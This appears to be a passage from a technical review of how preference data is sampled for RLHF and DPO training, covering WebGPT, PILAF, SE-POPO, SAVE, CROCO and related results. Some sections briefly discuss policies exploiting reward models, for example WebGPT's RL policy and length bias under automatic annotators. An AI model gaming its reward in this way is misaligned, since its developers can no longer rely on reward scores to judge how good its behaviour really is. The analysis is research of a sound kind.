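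The evidence for summaries is noisy because training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 30,000 online labels beat one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance could also explain much of a 64% win rate.

Labellers also rewarded copying. The online policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made its summaries accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit posts and 29 of 30 for news). Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick.

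This may explain why, surprisingly, people preferred the model trained on preferences without cloning to the one first trained on human-written summaries. They chose it 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. The cloned version paraphrased more and made more factual mistakes, but it scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human summaries.

### WebGPT's cloned browser user

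In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The original model could not use the browser's commands, so it could not produce answers for people to compare. The team therefore used behaviour cloning, training the model on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser.

They then collected about 21,500 comparisons and used around 16,000 of them to train reward models. The answers came from models that varied in size and training method, but mainly from clones and from best-of-*n* selection, in which the clone generates *n* answers and the one with the highest reward model score is kept.

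People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the behaviour-cloned model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model produced answers that people preferred to the cloned model's 58% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-*n* selection brought little benefit.

Nakano and colleagues suggest that the reward model's training data could be part of the reason. That data included many answers like those that best-of-64 selects but fewer like those that reinforcement learning produces, which may have made the reward model easier to exploit through reinforcement learning.

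The theory of coverage supports this explanation. Best-of-64 selection can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 64, so if all the labelled answers had come from the clone, the multiplier 𝒞 in Tang and colleagues' bound would be at most about 5.7. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how much it can raise an answer's probability.

The result could also have other explanations. Best-of-64 uses far more computation for each question. It can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Unlike reinforcement learning, it needs no tuning. The team did not train a second reward model on answers from the reinforcement-learning policy, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

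Tuning the clone's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the original gap between it and the reinforcement-learning policy. An experiment with a poorly tuned clone can therefore overstate how much preference training adds.

### Collecting preferences in batches

Ziegler and colleagues had enough trouble with continuous collection that they planned to switch to batches, where developers finish training the policy on a frozen reward model before they label a new batch of its answers. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues similarly collected human labels in 2022 on answers from their current best policy to train a new reward model.

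*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting more preferences partway through training as standard practice. Iterative DPO collects them in rounds, as does the on-policy DPO that Kim, Yun and colleagues analysed. Online DPO collects them for every small training batch, which is practical only with an automatic annotator.

Developers disagree on what the first batch should contain. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that some teams begin with the model's own answers, while others first train on answers from other sources.

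### PILAF: correcting a mismatch in DPO

Most of the recent comparisons use DPO, which doesn't fit a separate reward model. They therefore show how the sampler affects the trained policy, but don't directly measure the accuracy of a reward model.

Feng and colleagues argue that drawing both answers from the current policy makes DPO train inefficiently. Let Δr_π be the difference between two answers in DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), and Δr* the true difference. DPO changes the policy in the direction

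$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\pi))\,\nabla\Delta r_\pi\,\big]$$

but the quickest way to improve the true objective, which is expected reward minus the KL penalty, is to move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\pi)\,\nabla\Delta r_\pi\,\big]$$

The logistic function σ flattens large differences. A reward error of 2 produces an error of 0.46 in the predicted preference if the true reward difference is 1 and the policy implies −1, but an error of only 0.10 if the true difference is 4 and the policy implies 2. DPO therefore corrects the second mistake much less strongly, although both matter equally for the true objective.

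PILAF compensates by drawing pairs with a large implied difference more often, roughly in proportion to 1/σ′(Δr_π). Relative to evenly matched pairs, pairs with an implied difference of 2 appear about 2.4 times as often as they would under ordinary sampling. Obvious winners provide little information per label, as noted earlier, but PILAF includes more of them so that training corrects the mistakes that matter most for the true objective.

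In practice, half of the pairs come from the current policy as usual. For the other half, one answer comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates its differences from the reference model, and the other from a version that reduces them. If *h* and *h*_ref are the logits that the two models assign to the next token, these versions use

$$(1+\beta)\,h-\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\beta)\,h+\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

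Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the current policy gives the first a probability of 80% while the reference gives it 50%. With β = 0.1, the two versions give it 82% and 78%. These small shifts add up over an answer of several hundred tokens.

The researchers tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with another reward model as the annotator. All runs started from the same policy, which had already trained on one batch of ordinary samples. These are the results after a second round of iterative DPO:

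| Source of the pairs | Reward | KL divergence from SFT model | Reward minus 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Current policy and SFT model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, which Feng and colleagues treat as a 40% saving in labels. Generating each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation. In online DPO, PILAF again had the best combined score, −6.42 compared with −7.11 for ordinary sampling.

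The simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model that the theory assumes, so the saving could differ with human labellers. PILAF offers no advantage for the first batch from a clone, because the current policy and the reference are then the same model and both adjusted versions are identical to the clone.

### Keeping the clone as one half of each pair

Developers could keep using the clone by comparing its answers with those of the improving policy. Chen and colleagues argue that these comparisons soon become uninformative because the improved policy's answers are nearly always preferred.

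The team tested this with iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model. In one version, both answers came from the latest policy. In the other, one came from the latest policy and one from the initial SFT model. A reward model provided the labels and measured the results:

| Round | Pairing | Win rate against the SFT model | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Latest policy with itself | 87.0% | −3.35 |
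| 2 | Latest policy with SFT model | 86.8% | −4.09 |
| 3 | Latest policy with itself | 91.2% | −0.02 |
| 3 | Latest policy with SFT model | 89.4% | −2.63 |

The paper's text and main results indicate that its table swaps the two third-round rewards. If so, pairing with the SFT model was enough for the policy to learn to beat it, but the policy's answers improved much less after that. Win rates against the SFT model hardly show the difference, because both policies already win nearly every comparison.

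Feng and colleagues also tested pairs of this kind, with a modified version of the DPO loss. These pairs gave the lowest reward in both iterative and online DPO.

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise called SE-POPO, which keeps the second sampler fixed for a while and then replaces it with an improved policy. They prove that the number of labels it needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range, *R*, whereas earlier guarantees grew exponentially. With constants left out, *R*⁷ is smaller than e^*R* only when *R* is above about 21.

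SE-POPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 36.1% for ordinary iterative DPO. The method also rewards exploration, so the gain does not come only from the choice of sampler.

### Selecting the better answers

Developers can also improve a sampler without changing the model by generating several answers and keeping the best. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a simple setting where each answer is a number and the reward falls with the squared distance from the correct one. Each pair consists of the best of *K* answers and an ordinary sample.

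With large *K*, selection helps most when the policy is far from the target. If the policy's average answer is three standard deviations from the target, the comparison provides about five times as much information as one between two ordinary samples. Near the target, it provides at most three quarters as much. This suggests selecting strongly in the early rounds and less in the later ones.

They also tested selection on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model. The baseline trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models. A second version replaced the preferred answers with the best of the SFT model's own, as scored by a reward model. It beat the baseline 52.7% of the time. A third version continued training from the second, using the best of the second version's answers. It beat the second version 52.1% of the time and the baseline 58.6% of the time.

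These gains are small, and the results do not show how much the sampler contributed to them, because other things changed too. The preferred answers came from a different model and went through a selection step that the original answers did not. The third version also had more training.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) sampled six answers to each prompt from the starting model. In several cases, DPO did better with two of these chosen at random than with the best and worst. The paper tuned the source of the pairs for each method, along with whether to clone the dataset's preferred answers first. This extra cloning reduces the mismatch between the policy and the data without requiring new answers.

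### When other models' answers work better

The strongest evidence against always sampling from the clone comes from Sun and colleagues. They trained three models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's answers or on the model's own. The same reward model labelled both sets, so differences in annotators could not explain the results. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before DPO | Other models' answers | Its own answers |
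|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B SFT | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The Zephyr model, which had been trained by behaviour cloning but not on preferences, gained more than twice as much from other models' answers as from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models'. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own answers.

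Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model first needs varied answers to learn roughly what people prefer, then high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. The results of a second round fit this explanation. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on other models' answers and then its own, but only 23.8% when it trained on other models' answers twice.

Zephyr's result could be due to the variety of the answers in UltraFeedback, their quality, or both. Some of the models that wrote those answers were much stronger than Zephyr, so they may have shown it better behaviour that it rarely produced itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare Zephyr's answers with those of several other models of similar ability.

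A test with a weaker outside model gave a different result. In *CROCO* (2026), Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs selected from 64 answers to each prompt. They then repeated the training with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores over seven languages, for training on all the languages together:

| Training | EuroLLM's own answers | Aya's answers |
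|---|---|---|
| DPO on selected pairs | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |
| Cloning the highest-scoring answers | 0.0 points | −6.8 points |

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the gains require the model's own answers. But the averages for DPO differ by only 0.2 points, and aya's answers worked better in Danish. The gap was larger in some single-language runs. In Italian, for example, EuroLLM gained 3.6 points from its own answers and lost 0.5 with aya's.

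The source of the answers mattered far more for cloning than for DPO. Cloning teaches the model to reproduce the weaker model's answers, whereas DPO trains it to prefer the better of two answers, which can be useful even when both are weak.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of using another model. Aya is weaker than EuroLLM, and in the main experiment it generated its answers at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. If the test reused those settings, Aya's answers to each prompt were probably much more alike than EuroLLM's. The team did not try the reverse, training Aya on EuroLLM's answers.

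### Effects on the accuracy of a reward model

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether fresh answers make a separate reward model more accurate, a question that comparisons of DPO policies don't answer. Their method, SAVE, needs no new preference labels.

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers and the reward model scores them. A small added component predicts the average score for that prompt. Answers that score well above the prediction are labelled good, those well below it are labelled bad, and those close to it are discarded. The reward model then trains to separate good answers from bad ones more clearly, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

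The team started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on six benchmarks of answer pairs. These are the average accuracies:

| Further training of the reward model | 3-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More existing preference data | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| SAVE with answers from a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE with answers from the improving policy | 76.7% | 77.3% |

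The comparison between the frozen and improving policies comes closest to isolating the effect of the sampler, because the method and the starting models are the same. The improving policy's advantage was 0.3 points with the smaller model and 0.8 with the larger one. About two thirds of the larger gain came from a single benchmark, JudgeBench, so that gain may not be a general improvement.

These benchmarks consist of other models' answers, so they do not measure accuracy on the final policy's own answers, where updating the sampler should help most. Wang and colleagues also trained a new policy on the finished reward model. With the larger policy, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% when training on the original reward model. This shows that the improved reward model was useful for training, but the team did not repeat the test with the reward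 model from the frozen policy.

SAVE's labels come from the reward model's own scores, so SAVE could reinforce that model's mistakes. A simpler version that paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group brought almost no gain, with an average accuracy of 76.0% or 76.1%. The researchers think this pairing forced the reward model to separate equally good answers, and so taught it superficial differences.

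Developers can also adapt a reward model without new answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the SFT model's answers becomes a statistically inconsistent estimate as the policy changes. It proposes periodically retraining the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the SFT model was.

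Reweighting significantly improved summarisation and chat models over the baselines. It requires knowing the probability that the SFT model gave to each labelled answer, which developers can calculate if they collected the data from their own SFT model. However, reweighting cannot make up for kinds of answer that the SFT model never wrote.

### The case for a single initial dataset

A fixed dataset is much easier to manage when people provide the labels. In the 2019 study, continuous collection linked labelling, reward-model training and policy training in one system, so a fault in any part stopped everything. The labelling company often identified an unreliable worker only after some of that person's labels had entered training. The team thinks this made it harder to notice that labellers were rewarding copying. With a fixed dataset, developers can check every label before training begins.

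Labelling in parallel also saves time. If 100 people each make 60 comparisons an hour, they can label 60,000 pairs from a clone in ten working hours. Splitting the work into 20 batches and training the policy for a day between batches would add 19 days of waiting. Four batches would add only three days, which is one reason to prefer a few rounds to continuous collection.

Developers can reuse a fixed dataset to compare training methods, fit several reward models or train a later model. Nakano and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model partly on comparisons they had collected to evaluate other versions of the system. Zephyr's results show that a dataset can be useful even for training a model very different from those that generated its answers.

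Later rounds do not always improve the policy. Online collection made almost no difference on the 2019 style tasks, for which 5,000 labels were already enough. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared fixed pairs from the starting model with online DPO on Danish tasks. The fixed pairs raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by no more than 0.2. The comparison was unequal because online DPO had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from instead of 64. The researchers suspect that repeated training on the reward model's scores also amplified its biases.

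Automatic annotators make frequent new rounds of labelling practical, which creates a risk specific to them. A reward model can label thousands of new pairs almost at once, but if it consistently overrates long answers, each round can make the policy's answers longer. Asking people to label a small sample from each round would show whether the policy is still improving by their standards.
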